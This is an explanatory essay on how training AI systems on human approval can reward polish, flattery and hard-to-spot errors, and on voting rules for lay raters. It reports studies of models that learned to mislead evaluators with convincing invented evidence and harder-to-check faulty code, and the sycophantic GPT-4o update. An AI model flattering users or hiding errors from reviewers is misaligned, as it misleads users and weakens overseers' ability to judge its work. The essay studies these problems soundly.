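Assume that employees respond to two things in a report, its substance *S* and its polish *P*:

rating = *S* + *P*

Substance and polish vary equally across the drafts and are independent, so a polished draft is no more likely than any other to be accurate. Below, one unit is one standard deviation of substance.

This rating is a decent way to judge a fixed pile of drafts. It correlates with substance at 0.71, and it doesn't systematically overrate a randomly picked draft, whose expected polish is average. But picking the top-rated draft selects for polish as well as substance. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The rating's standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4 units, so the top draft's rating is about 3.5 units above average. Substance and polish each contribute half of that, about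 1.8 units. The company gets a much better report than usual, but the gain in substance is only half the gain in rating.

More generally,

gain in substance = 2.5 × (σₛ² + ρσₛσₚ) / σ

where σₛ and σₚ are the standard deviations of substance and polish, ρ is the correlation between them, and σ is the standard deviation of the rating.

| How the drafts vary | Gain in substance | Gain in polish |
|---|---|---|
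| Polish varies as much as substance | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Polish varies twice as much | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Polish varies twice as much, and polished drafts tend to have less substance (ρ = −0.6) | −0.3 | 4.4 |

In the second row, polish accounts for 80% of the improvement in the rating. In the third, the company would have done slightly better to pick a draft at random. That could happen if the system has a fixed number of pages and every chart displaces the coverage of a competitor. If the drafts don't differ in substance, the whole gain in the rating comes from polish.

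A larger panel doesn't fix this, because the employees share the taste for polish.

Unlike picking among finished drafts, training changes what the system writes. Each time the developer adjusts the system to get higher scores from the *reward model* (the model that predicts people's ratings), its later drafts change, so it can develop kinds of polish that none of the first 100 drafts had.

### An experiment with human evaluators

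Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training of this kind makes people worse at judging the results. They trained small language models on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem, which counted as correct only if it passed all of about 34 tests.

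For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for them, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had checked programs in much the same way, by writing two or three simple tests.

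Then 35 people recruited online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

| | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgments, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
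|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers and programs were hardly more accurate after training, but people approved them more often. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. On those problems, the share of faulty programs that people caught fell from about 70% to 52%.

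These figures are for individuals, but Condorcet's formula gives a rough estimate for a panel. If evaluators erred independently and every program were equally hard to judge, a majority vote of five would have cut the error rate on programs from 31% to 18% before training, but only from 46% to 42% after training. In the first reading setup, a vote would have reduced errors from 43% to 37% before training, but increased them from 58.5% to 66% after training, because the typical evaluator was then wrong more often than right.

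The evaluators worked at least as hard after the model was trained. They still used the full three minutes on the reading task, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Before training, the model's faulty programs typically failed the first test an evaluator tried, but after training, many passed all of the evaluator's three to five tests and still failed others. The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes evaluators usually looked for first. On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained model's inventions more convincing.

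To check whether the flawed rewards were the cause, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers and the full sets of tests. Correctness improved, and the models misled people far less often when they were wrong.

The evaluators were not quite lay raters, since the students could all program. The researchers had also dropped ten people from each group during a practice phase, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. An ordinary panel would probably have kept those people. The programming result comes from training on a weak set of tests, which may not be the same as training on votes.

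### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raised a more serious challenge in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the original code and found that the reward models in the reading task received only the question, the two answers and the argument. Without the story, the models couldn't check whether the argument was true.

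The model in training was also given little of the story. The code cut each story to less than a tenth of the average story length, and another AI model judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough to answer the question. The model in training could therefore do little except guess and argue well. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

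They then corrected the setup for the reward model based on human preferences by giving both models the full story, replacing the old language model with a newer one, and having the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

The original researchers replied to Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't read everything. Their paper hadn't mentioned this, and Chandna and colleagues consider it a bug that a developer would normally fix. The reading results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. The programming results are less affected, although the experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged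 dense, unreadable code.

The bug is relevant to lay raters, though, because an employee who knows nothing about the Portuguese market is in much the same position as a reward model that wasn't given the story. If the AI system also lacks good sales figures, its drafts can't differ much in substance, so training can only make them more convincing. Together, the two experiments suggest that the effect of approval training depends heavily on what the rater can check and what information the system has.

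Nobody has repeated the human part of the experiment with the repaired setup. The model that reached 72% accuracy still made errors, and people might have found them more convincing than the errors it made before training.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can produce misleading models, and they point out that training on user feedback has already done so in a real product. The best-documented case is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

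The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It said the ratings probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with and without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much they contributed.

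Before launch, the company gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests also looked good, but none measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't name flattery as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. The company launched the update despite these concerns.

The trial with users was unlikely to catch the fault, because it measured much the same thing that the training had rewarded. If users' ratings had pushed the model towards flattery, other users would probably like the flattery too.

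The rollout ended on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, after watching early use and feedback, OpenAI had decided the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for flattery before each launch, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users' reactions look good.

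### Do people rate flattery higher?

The update changed several things at once, so it can't show how much people liked the flattery itself. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans that isolated the flattery. In the first two, people imagined being in a dispute and read a single reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The disputes came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person in the participant's role to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either took their side or didn't.

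| Effect of an approving reply | Imagined disputes | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the reply's quality (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.64 and +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

People also trusted the approving model more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Some called it objective or fair when it had only repeated their own view. Telling them a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but did not reduce the effect of flattery on their judgment. A warm, human tone also made little difference.

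Earlier evidence was less clear. Raters who compared rewritten answers showed no preference for agreement, and lay people who read replies to strangers on Reddit found the friendly ones about as helpful as the therapist-like ones. The results may differ because those raters were judging answers to someone else, while the people in these experiments were flattered themselves or imagined themselves in that position. But the effect wasn't larger for real conflicts than for imagined ones, so a personal stake in the outcome may not be necessary.

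Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with disapproving ones but left out neutral replies, partly because people tended to read those as approving. This is an important gap, because the higher ratings for approval might mean that people dislike being told off more than they like flattery. Either way, a model trained on such ratings would learn to avoid telling people they were wrong.

It is also hard to say whether people in the third experiment were misled, because nobody knew who was at fault in their conflicts, and some may have been right to stand firm. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had already judged the participants to be in the wrong, so their extra confidence looks more like an error.

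The effect on ratings is modest. In the chat experiment, the margins of error imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points. Someone who got the approving model would therefore give a higher rating than someone who got the other one about 59% of the time. You could easily miss a preference this small in a handful of conversations, but a company that collects millions of ratings would detect it, and training on those ratings would push the model towards being more approving.

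Current models already tend to side with users. The researchers tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When the Reddit forum's community had sided against the writer of a post, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. You would expect these results if training on approval had caused the tendency, but they don't show that it did.

### Choosing a model to win votes

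A developer can select for approval without training on it, by testing many versions of a model on a voting site and releasing the most popular one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million votes on Chatbot Arena and found that a few companies did this on a large scale. In the month before it released Llama 4, Meta privately tested as many as 27 versions. The site didn't require companies to publish every result, so they could publish only their best score.

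Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the site. They began the study after their model seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than its rivals.

Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It also disputed the size of the effect. The original paper's simulation had suggested that private testing could add more than 100 points to a score, but Arena said the researchers had picked the spread of scores arbitrarily. Arena estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, enough to win 51.6% of the votes against an equal rival. The advantage fades as new visitors vote, and Arena said it would mark a heavily tested model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes.

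Fresh votes remove the effect of luck but not of a bias that visitors share. If all 27 versions were equally appealing, the winner would have won by luck, and its lead wouldn't carry over to new votes. But if the versions really differed in how much visitors liked their presentation, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of the 27 would be about 40 points above the typical version, and new visitors with the same tastes would confirm its lead.

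Arena said that any sizeable gain has to come from a substantial improvement in the model. That is true if improvement means that visitors like the model more. But visitors may vote for answers because of their formatting and length as well as their substance, so a gain doesn't necessarily mean that the model does better work.

Private testing also gives companies data, because each vote comes with a visitor's request. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, compared with 30% for 83 open-weight models combined. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of requests taken from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

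Arena fairly objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not hold for human votes. The rise also doesn't show whether the model gave better answers or had just adapted to the kind of request on the test.

### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human feedback discourages only the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the errors that remain are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. People also write for approval, but the researchers say that training optimises an AI system for it more strongly.

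Suppose, for example, that a system's market reports contain 50 plain errors and 50 hidden ones. Reviewers catch 80% of the plain errors and 10% of the hidden ones, and each round of training removes the errors they catch.

| | Plain errors | Hidden errors | Share that reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 45% |
| After one round | 10 | 45 | 23% |
| After two rounds | 2 | 40.5 | 13% |

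The reports have improved and now contain 58% fewer errors in total. But reviewers notice only about six errors, down from 45, so someone who counted their objections would think that training had removed 87% of the errors. The reviewers' approval has therefore become a worse guide to how good the system is.

The faulty programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues fit this pattern, since they contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators usually looked for. The table may therefore be too optimistic. It assumes that training only removes errors, but training could also reward new ones, such as invented evidence that sounds convincing. Bowkis and colleagues say that AI research could contain more errors than comparable human research even after people have reviewed it. That depends on whether training creates hidden errors faster than it removes obvious ones, which nobody has measured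 on this kind of work.

Their main concern is research into whether advanced AI is safe, where finding out too late could be catastrophic. Comparing AI-written papers with each other may not help, because papers from the same system could all contain the same hidden error if the same reward model shaped them.

### When approval training improves the work

Selecting for approval can still make work better. In the first two rows of the draft example, substance rises along with polish, and it would rise further if the company chose from 1,000 drafts instead of 100. A company that refused to use ratings because they are biased would give up that improvement. Selection makes the work worse only if more polish means less substance, as in the third row.

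The strongest evidence for this is the repaired reading experiment, in which accuracy rose by 23 percentage points with a reward model based on human preferences. That model was given the full story and instructed to judge whether the answer was correct, so it was better equipped than most lay raters. Bowkis and colleagues also think that reliable human feedback on writing helps explain why AI models write well. OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as often useful even after withdrawing its update.

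Developers can also combine ratings with other signals. Suppose an analyst checks each of the 100 drafts and scores it only on substance. The check is quick and unreliable, with random error that varies as much as substance does. If the company adds this score to the employees' rating and picks the draft with the highest total, the gain in substance rises from 1.8 to 2.0 units, and the gain in polish falls from 1.8 to 1.0. When polish varies twice as much as substance, the check raises the gain in substance from 1.1 to 1.7, but polish still gains 3.3.

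The weight given to each signal also matters. OpenAI says its main reward signal had been limiting flattery until other changes weakened its influence. In the draft example, a company that counted the employees' rating five times as heavily as the analyst's check would lose most of the check's benefit.

A second signal helps only if it doesn't share the first one's bias. For example, an analyst who traces the market-size figure to its source would mark down every draft that applied it to all of Iberia, however good the draft's charts were.

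## Rules for combining votes other than the majority

The bicycle maker can change how it combines its employees' votes, even though it can't easily change what they like or know. Some rules combine the same votes in a different way, while others require extra information from employees, such as a guess about how their colleagues will vote.

### When a plain majority is already the best rule

Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, worked out when no other rule can improve on a majority vote. In the simplest case, raters err independently and each has the same chance ρ, below one half, of getting any report wrong. Let ν be the share of reports that are faulty. The majority then gives the same verdict as an ideal rule that knows both numbers if and only if

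ρ < ν < 1 − ρ

Suppose each rater is wrong 30% of the time and 20% of reports are faulty, so the condition fails. If three of five raters reject a report, the chance that it is faulty is only 37%, because sound reports are much more common. The ideal rule would accept that report and reject one only if at least four raters did. This rule is ideal in the sense that it makes the fewest wrong verdicts, counting a missed fault the same as a false alarm. But a company about to open a shop would want someone to check a report with a 37% chance of being faulty.

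Lay raters often miss faults more than they raise false alarms, which makes the best rule very different from a majority vote. Each member of the earlier panel rejects 40% of faulty reports and accepts 90% of sound ones. A rejection is strong evidence of a fault, because faulty reports are four times as likely as sound ones to receive it. An acceptance is weak evidence that a report is sound, because the corresponding ratio is only one and a half. If eleven such raters vote independently and 20 of 100 reports are faulty, rejecting a report when at least four raters object gives the fewest wrong verdicts.

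| Reject the report if | Faulty reports caught (of 20) | Sound reports rejected (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| At least six of eleven object | 5 | almost none |
| At least four object | 14 | 1 or 2 |
| Anyone objects | 20 | 55 |

By moving the threshold, the company catches nearly three times as many faulty reports from the same votes. The theorem covers only raters who catch more than half of the faults, but the same arithmetic works for weaker raters too. To choose the threshold, though, the company has to know its raters' error rates, and it has no answer key to measure them with.

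### Estimating each rater's error rates

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed, with patient records in mind, how to estimate raters' error rates without knowing the true answers. The method needs only ordinary votes, but raters have to vote on many of the same items. A computer usually starts by treating the majority verdicts as provisional answers. It compares each rater's votes with those answers to estimate what share of faulty reports the rater catches and what share of sound ones the rater passes. Then it uses these rates to re-estimate how likely each report is to be faulty. The new answers change the raters' estimated rates, so it repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

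The table shows the second step for one report, assuming for simplicity that each rater is equally accurate on faulty and sound reports.

| Employee | Estimated accuracy | Vote | Chance of this vote if the report is faulty | Chance if it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Reject | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 90% | Reject | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 60% | Accept | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| D | 60% | Accept | 0.4 | 0.6 |
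| E | 60% | Accept | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All five votes | | | 0.0518 | 0.0022 |

The majority accepts the report, but these votes are 24 times as likely if the report is faulty as if it is sound. Even if only a fifth of all reports are faulty, this one has an 86% chance of being faulty.

Multiplying these chances amounts to giving each rater ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) votes, where *p* is the rater's accuracy. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proves that no rule based on accuracy does better when raters are independent. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20 votes, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The market analyst, who is right 90% of the time, therefore outvotes four colleagues who are right 60% of the time, and it would take six of them to overrule her.

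The method can help considerably when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on simulated raters, with three labels per item. When the raters missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, it recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for majority vote. However, real raters develop shared misconceptions, which simulated raters have only if someone programs them in.

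### How a shared bias passes for skill

Suppose five employees judge 20 reports. A, B and C are swayed by good charts, while D and E trace the figures to their sources and are always right.

| Reports | A, B and C | D and E |
|---|---|---|
| 10 sound | Accept | Accept |
| 4 faulty, with poor charts | Reject | Reject |
| 6 faulty, with good charts | Accept | Reject |

The majority accepts the six faulty reports with good charts, so the computer provisionally counts them as sound. By those answers, A, B and C have made no mistakes, while D and E seem to have rejected six of 16 sound reports and so appear too strict. When the computer recalculates the answers, it treats A, B and C as fully reliable, so the answers stay the same and the process stops.

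| | True rates | Estimated rates |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Catch 40% of faulty reports, pass 100% of sound ones | Catch 100%, pass 100% |
| D and E | Catch 100%, pass 100% | Catch 100%, pass 62.5% |

A better starting point wouldn't solve the problem, because the wrong answer fits the votes better under the method's assumptions. The method assumes that raters err independently, so it treats every shared mistake as a coincidence. If D and E are right, three people made the same six mistakes. If D and E are wrong, only two people made the same six mistakes, which is a smaller coincidence. Hiring more people who like charts would make the wrong answer fit even better.

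*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes the same problem in AI models. It uses Dawid and Skene's method to estimate an upper limit on how often two models agree on a false claim, though the estimate can fall below the measured rate. *JABER* (2026) proposes a method for mixed panels of people and AI models that continues to consider both correctness and shared bias as explanations for agreement as more judgments come in. In *Identifying and Accounting for Task-Dependent Bias in Crowdsourcing*, Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz (2015) modelled how features of a task relate to workers' mistakes. A company could use that idea to give less weight to approval of reports with good charts, but it would first need some reports whose quality it already knew.

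The method has two more problems on vaguely specified tasks. Like MACE, it makes an employee who interprets the request differently from the others look unreliable. It also needs a history of votes, which a company that orders a single market report does not have.

### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule under which a better-informed minority can win, without any record of the raters' past accuracy. Each rater gives a verdict and predicts what share of the other raters will give each verdict. The winning verdict is the one that gets more votes than the raters predicted.

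Suppose 65% of raters call the bicycle report complete, but on average they expect 80% to do so. "Incomplete" wins because it gets 35% of the votes, more than the 20% they expected.

To see why this could be right, suppose 90% of raters call a report complete when it is, and 65% do when it omits two competitors. Most raters say "complete" in both cases, so the majority verdict doesn't distinguish them. Raters who roughly know these two rates, but not which kind of report they have, will predict that somewhere in between, such as 80%, will say "complete". If only 65% do, the report must be the incomplete kind. If it were complete, 90% would say so, which is more than predicted, and the rule would select "complete".

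Real raters don't know such rates, but their predictions of how others will vote can serve a similar purpose. When Prelec and colleagues asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg expected to be in the minority. Confidence ratings cannot replace these predictions. Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions with identical votes and confidence ratings but opposite correct answers, so no rule based only on votes and confidence could get both right.

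The rule therefore depends on some raters knowing better and knowing that most others don't. It fails if nobody notices the missing competitors, and it can fail if those who notice think the gap is obvious. Suppose they make up 35% of the panel and expect 60% of raters to say "incomplete", while everyone else expects 25% to. The average prediction is then about 37%, which is higher than the actual 35%, so "incomplete" loses.

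The rule can fail differently when a request is vague. If two employees think the report should help with the Porto shop and know that most colleagues don't, their verdict may be "surprisingly popular", meaning that it gets more votes than people predicted. The rule would then favour their reading, whether or not it is what the manager meant.

#### Tests on questions with known answers

Across 490 questions, Prelec and colleagues' rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge questions answered by Mechanical Turk workers. On most of those general knowledge questions, the workers' average prediction of the vote was close to an even split, so the predictions added little information to the votes themselves.

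In another test, people guessed the prices of artworks. Everyone knew that expensive art is rare, so each person leaned towards a low price. A vote counted this shared knowledge once per person. An average professional had a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 work as expensive, but a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. It works much like the lower threshold for rejecting reports, except that the raters' predictions set the threshold.

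Later results have been mixed. In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) had people predict sports results and American elections.

| Correct predictions | Majority | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football, students who did best on a quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Elections, everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% |
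| Elections, people who did best on a quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Elections, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Basketball, mostly fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

Most of these gaps are only a few games or races, so they could easily be luck. Still, the rule did better where a quiz showed that people knew the subject, and worse where people only said they knew it. Forecasting is also a hard test, because nobody knows the result of next week's game the way some people know the capital of Pennsylvania.

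*Enhancing Image Classification Capabilities of Crowdsourcing-Based Methods through Expanded Input Elicitation* (Yasmin, Grassel and colleagues, 2021) tested a task closer to finding a silent defect, in which Mechanical Turk workers looked for a particular shape, such as a bat, in a cluttered picture. The surprisingly popular rule was right 49% of the time, against 71% for the majority. It did worse partly because the workers guessed only which answer would win, not by how much. This produced many ties, which counted as failures.

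A modified rule did better, following the majority unless someone was 100% sure they had seen the shape and expected most people to miss it. Compared with a majority vote that broke ties the same way, the modified rule raised the share of shapes found from 47% to 60% and accuracy from 72% to 74%. For the market report, this rule would mean acting on an objection from one employee who is certain of it and expects to be outvoted.

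In the largest recent dataset, *SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026), using people's predictions of others' answers made the combined answers more accurate. In the study, 1,152 Mechanical Turk workers ranked countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by price, four or five at a time. Many also predicted the order others would give. When workers ranked four items, the best-known rules for combining rankings produced overall orders that correlated with the truth at 0.13 or 0.40, depending on the rule. Adding the predictions raised these figures to 0.54 and 0.62. But every item had a factual answer, unlike a market report as a whole.

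The rule doesn't seem to help with panels of AI models. Ai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, it is expected to do no better than a majority vote. They think models have less of the systematic bias that the rule corrects in people. They also calculated each model's "prediction" from how often the models had agreed before, instead of asking the model for it, so a model couldn't report that it had unusual information.

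### Scoring raters by how well they predict each other

Some raters are careless or dishonest rather than ignorant, and a company without an answer key can't easily identify them. *Peer prediction* pays or scores raters by how much their answers help predict other raters' answers. The idea is that two people who read the same report carefully will have noticed some of the same things, while a random answer doesn't help predict anyone else's.

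Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used the idea to evaluate and train language models. Several models answer a question. Another model, possibly a much weaker one, estimates the probability of one model's answer, first without help and then after reading another's. The model whose answer it read scores

ln P(other answer, after reading this one) − ln P(other answer)

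If reading the answer raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the score is about −0.7. Computing the score doesn't require the weak model to identify the right answer.

In theory, answering honestly under peer prediction is a stable strategy that scores at least as well as any other stable strategy, provided everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related. Qiu and colleagues prove that this still holds approximately when starting beliefs differ, if the pool of participants is large and varied. They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters to be deceptive. Further training on peer prediction scores restored most of its lost truthfulness, even though the model that calculated the scores was about 60 times smaller. Asking a small model to judge answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive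 models were 5 to 20 times its size.

The experiments involved no people, so they don't establish that the method works for lay raters. Unlike a language model, a lay rater also can't state the probability of a whole written answer. With yes-or-no votes, the company could calculate the probabilities, but it would again need a record of past votes.

Peer prediction rewards raters for reporting what they believe, which may be wrong. Suppose half the reports have good charts, and the employees approve 90% of those and 50% of the rest, or 70% overall. An approval based on good charts raises the predicted chance of a colleague's approval from 70% to 90%, so it earns ln(0.9/0.7), or about 0.25, when the colleague approves. If accuracy is unrelated to chart quality, a vote from someone who traced the figures leaves the prediction at 70% and earns nothing. Employees who notice this have a reason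 to stop tracing figures.

### Collecting votes until one side leads

A company that pays for each vote may not want a panel of fixed size. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of δ-margin Majority Voting for Quality Assurance*, analysed a rule that keeps asking new raters until one verdict leads by δ votes. If each rater is independently right with probability *p*, and φ = *p* / (1 − *p*), then

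P(final verdict right) = φ^δ / (1 + φ^δ)

The table gives this probability and the average number of votes needed, for a report that most raters judge correctly and for one that misleads most of them.

| Lead required | Right verdict, *p* = 75% | Average votes | Right verdict, *p* = 35% | Average votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 3.2 | 22% | 3.7 |
| 3 | 96% | 5.6 | 14% | 7.3 |
| 4 | 99% | 7.8 | 8% | 11.3 |

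The rule saves money on the first kind of report. A fixed panel needs eleven raters to be right about 97% of the time, while waiting for a lead of three votes gives almost the same accuracy with half as many raters. On the second kind, requiring a bigger lead makes the result less accurate, as a bigger panel did under Condorcet's theorem.

Slow votes are a useful warning, and the company could send any report still undecided after ten votes to a specialist. But this wouldn't catch a silent defect that only one employee in ten notices. If voting stops when one side leads by three, it ends after fewer than four votes on average, almost always in approval.

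Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis also show that if you think raters are as likely to be worse than chance as better than chance, the probability that the winning verdict is right stays at 50%, however lopsided the vote. Confidence in the result has to come from something outside the vote, such as a test of the raters on similar work.

The two leads don't have to be equal. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis mention flagging an account for money laundering only with a lead of three, but dismissing the alert with a lead of one. The bicycle maker might instead reject a report as soon as objections lead by one, and approve it only when approvals lead by three. With independent raters who each catch 40% of faulty reports and pass 90% of sound ones, this rule would catch 58% of faulty reports and reject 11% of sound ones, using an average of just over three votes per report.

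### Requiring agreement across opposed groups

On the social network X, volunteers write notes to correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. The site's Community Notes programme publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Raters supply simple ratings, and the software works out the camps from past ratings by fitting

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

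Here μ is the general level of ratings and *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is. The last term measures how well the note suits the rater's camp, and *i*ₙ is the helpfulness that remains once the camps are accounted for. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), a note must have an *i*ₙ of at least 0.40 and an *f*ₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, and meet some further conditions.

Suppose eight salespeople approve a market report and two accountants reject it. The report passes a majority vote with 80% approval. If the software treats the departments as opposite camps, it attributes the whole split to that opposition and gives the report a general rating only halfway between approval and rejection, which two more approvals from salespeople would not raise.

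Three employees wanted a growth forecast and two wanted help with the Porto shop, so a majority vote passed a report with only the forecast and hid the second reading of the request. A rule requiring both groups to agree could expose that reading, because it would pass only the report that covered both topics. If the manager just wanted a forecast, though, the rule would reject work that met her request.

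In February 2022, Community Notes adopted this rule in place of one based on the share of favourable ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) found that independent evaluators gave fewer negative scores to notes rated helpful after the change. The notes and the raters may also have changed in that time, so the new rule may not explain all of the improvement. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme in different languages, cites evidence that notes rated helpful also tend to be accurate, at least in some fields.

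The new rule's drawback is that it reached a verdict on a smaller share of notes than the old one, although that share grew with time. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that most notes never reach ordinary users and that the share rated helpful has broadly fallen since May 2024. Much of the difficulty in getting notes published comes from a penalty that deliberately keeps *i*ₙ low until a note has enough support, to protect against chance and against small groups voting together. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that even published notes can disappear as more ratings arrive.

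A social network can leave a note unpublished, but the bicycle maker has to decide what to do with its report. The company also has too few employees and past votes to find camps reliably, so it would probably have to use departments instead. Agreement between departments is good evidence only if they make different mistakes. Salespeople and accountants may disagree about budgets, for example, but both mistakenly trust a market-size figure that covers all of Iberia.

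## Helping lay raters judge better

If all five employees trust the Iberian market-size figure, no voting rule will reject it. But the company can change what it asks the employees to do, or give them help. The change could be as small as adding a few questions, or as large as having them judge a debate between two AI systems about the report instead of the report itself.

### Questions with checkable answers

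*Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk* (Kittur, Chi and Suh, 2008) tested a small change to a rating task, using 14 Wikipedia articles that experienced Wikipedia administrators had already rated. In the first experiment, Mechanical Turk workers earned five cents for scoring an article on qualities such as accuracy and neutrality and suggesting an improvement. In the second, workers had to count the article's references, images and sections and summarise it in four to six keywords before rating its overall quality.

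| | Ratings and a suggestion | Checkable questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per article | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Useless or copied text | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Correlation with the administrators | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Much of the improvement probably came from discouraging careless work. In the first experiment, eight of the 58 workers produced 73% of the suspicious responses. A worker can type "none" as a suggestion in a second, but inventing a believable number of references takes about as long as counting them. Careless answers are mostly noise, which a larger panel would also have reduced. The questions may also have reduced a shared bias by drawing workers' attention to things the administrators looked at, such as references.

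With only 14 articles, the rise in the correlation could easily be luck. The fall in useless responses is far too large for that.

For the market report, the company could ask which countries the market-size figure covers. An employee who has to write "Spain and Portugal" has found the error, even if she wasn't looking for one. Asking how many competitors' prices the report gives is less useful, because "three" looks like a good answer to someone who doesn't know there are five.

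### Criteria written by experts

A market analyst could tell lay raters how many competitors to look for by writing a criterion such as "the report gives prices for all five competitors". Criteria like this pass on some of the expert's knowledge, but lay raters still have to interpret them.

Lay raters often interpret expert frameworks differently from the experts. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers used such frameworks to rate how well people responded to someone in need of support. Their agreement with the experts, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.10 to 0.63 across the parts of the frameworks, with a median of 0.33. The workers were also too generous, perhaps because they gave people credit for meaning well.

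Even a researcher can misread criteria without knowing the reasoning behind them. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) describes criteria that drew on the views of the communities concerned. One of the researchers, who had not worked directly with the participants, used the criteria to judge whether images were culturally appropriate. This researcher's agreement with another annotator varied considerably by object and was particularly low for images of guide canes, which blind people use to detect obstacles. The researcher had read one criterion as a ban on all decoration, which was stricter than its writer intended.

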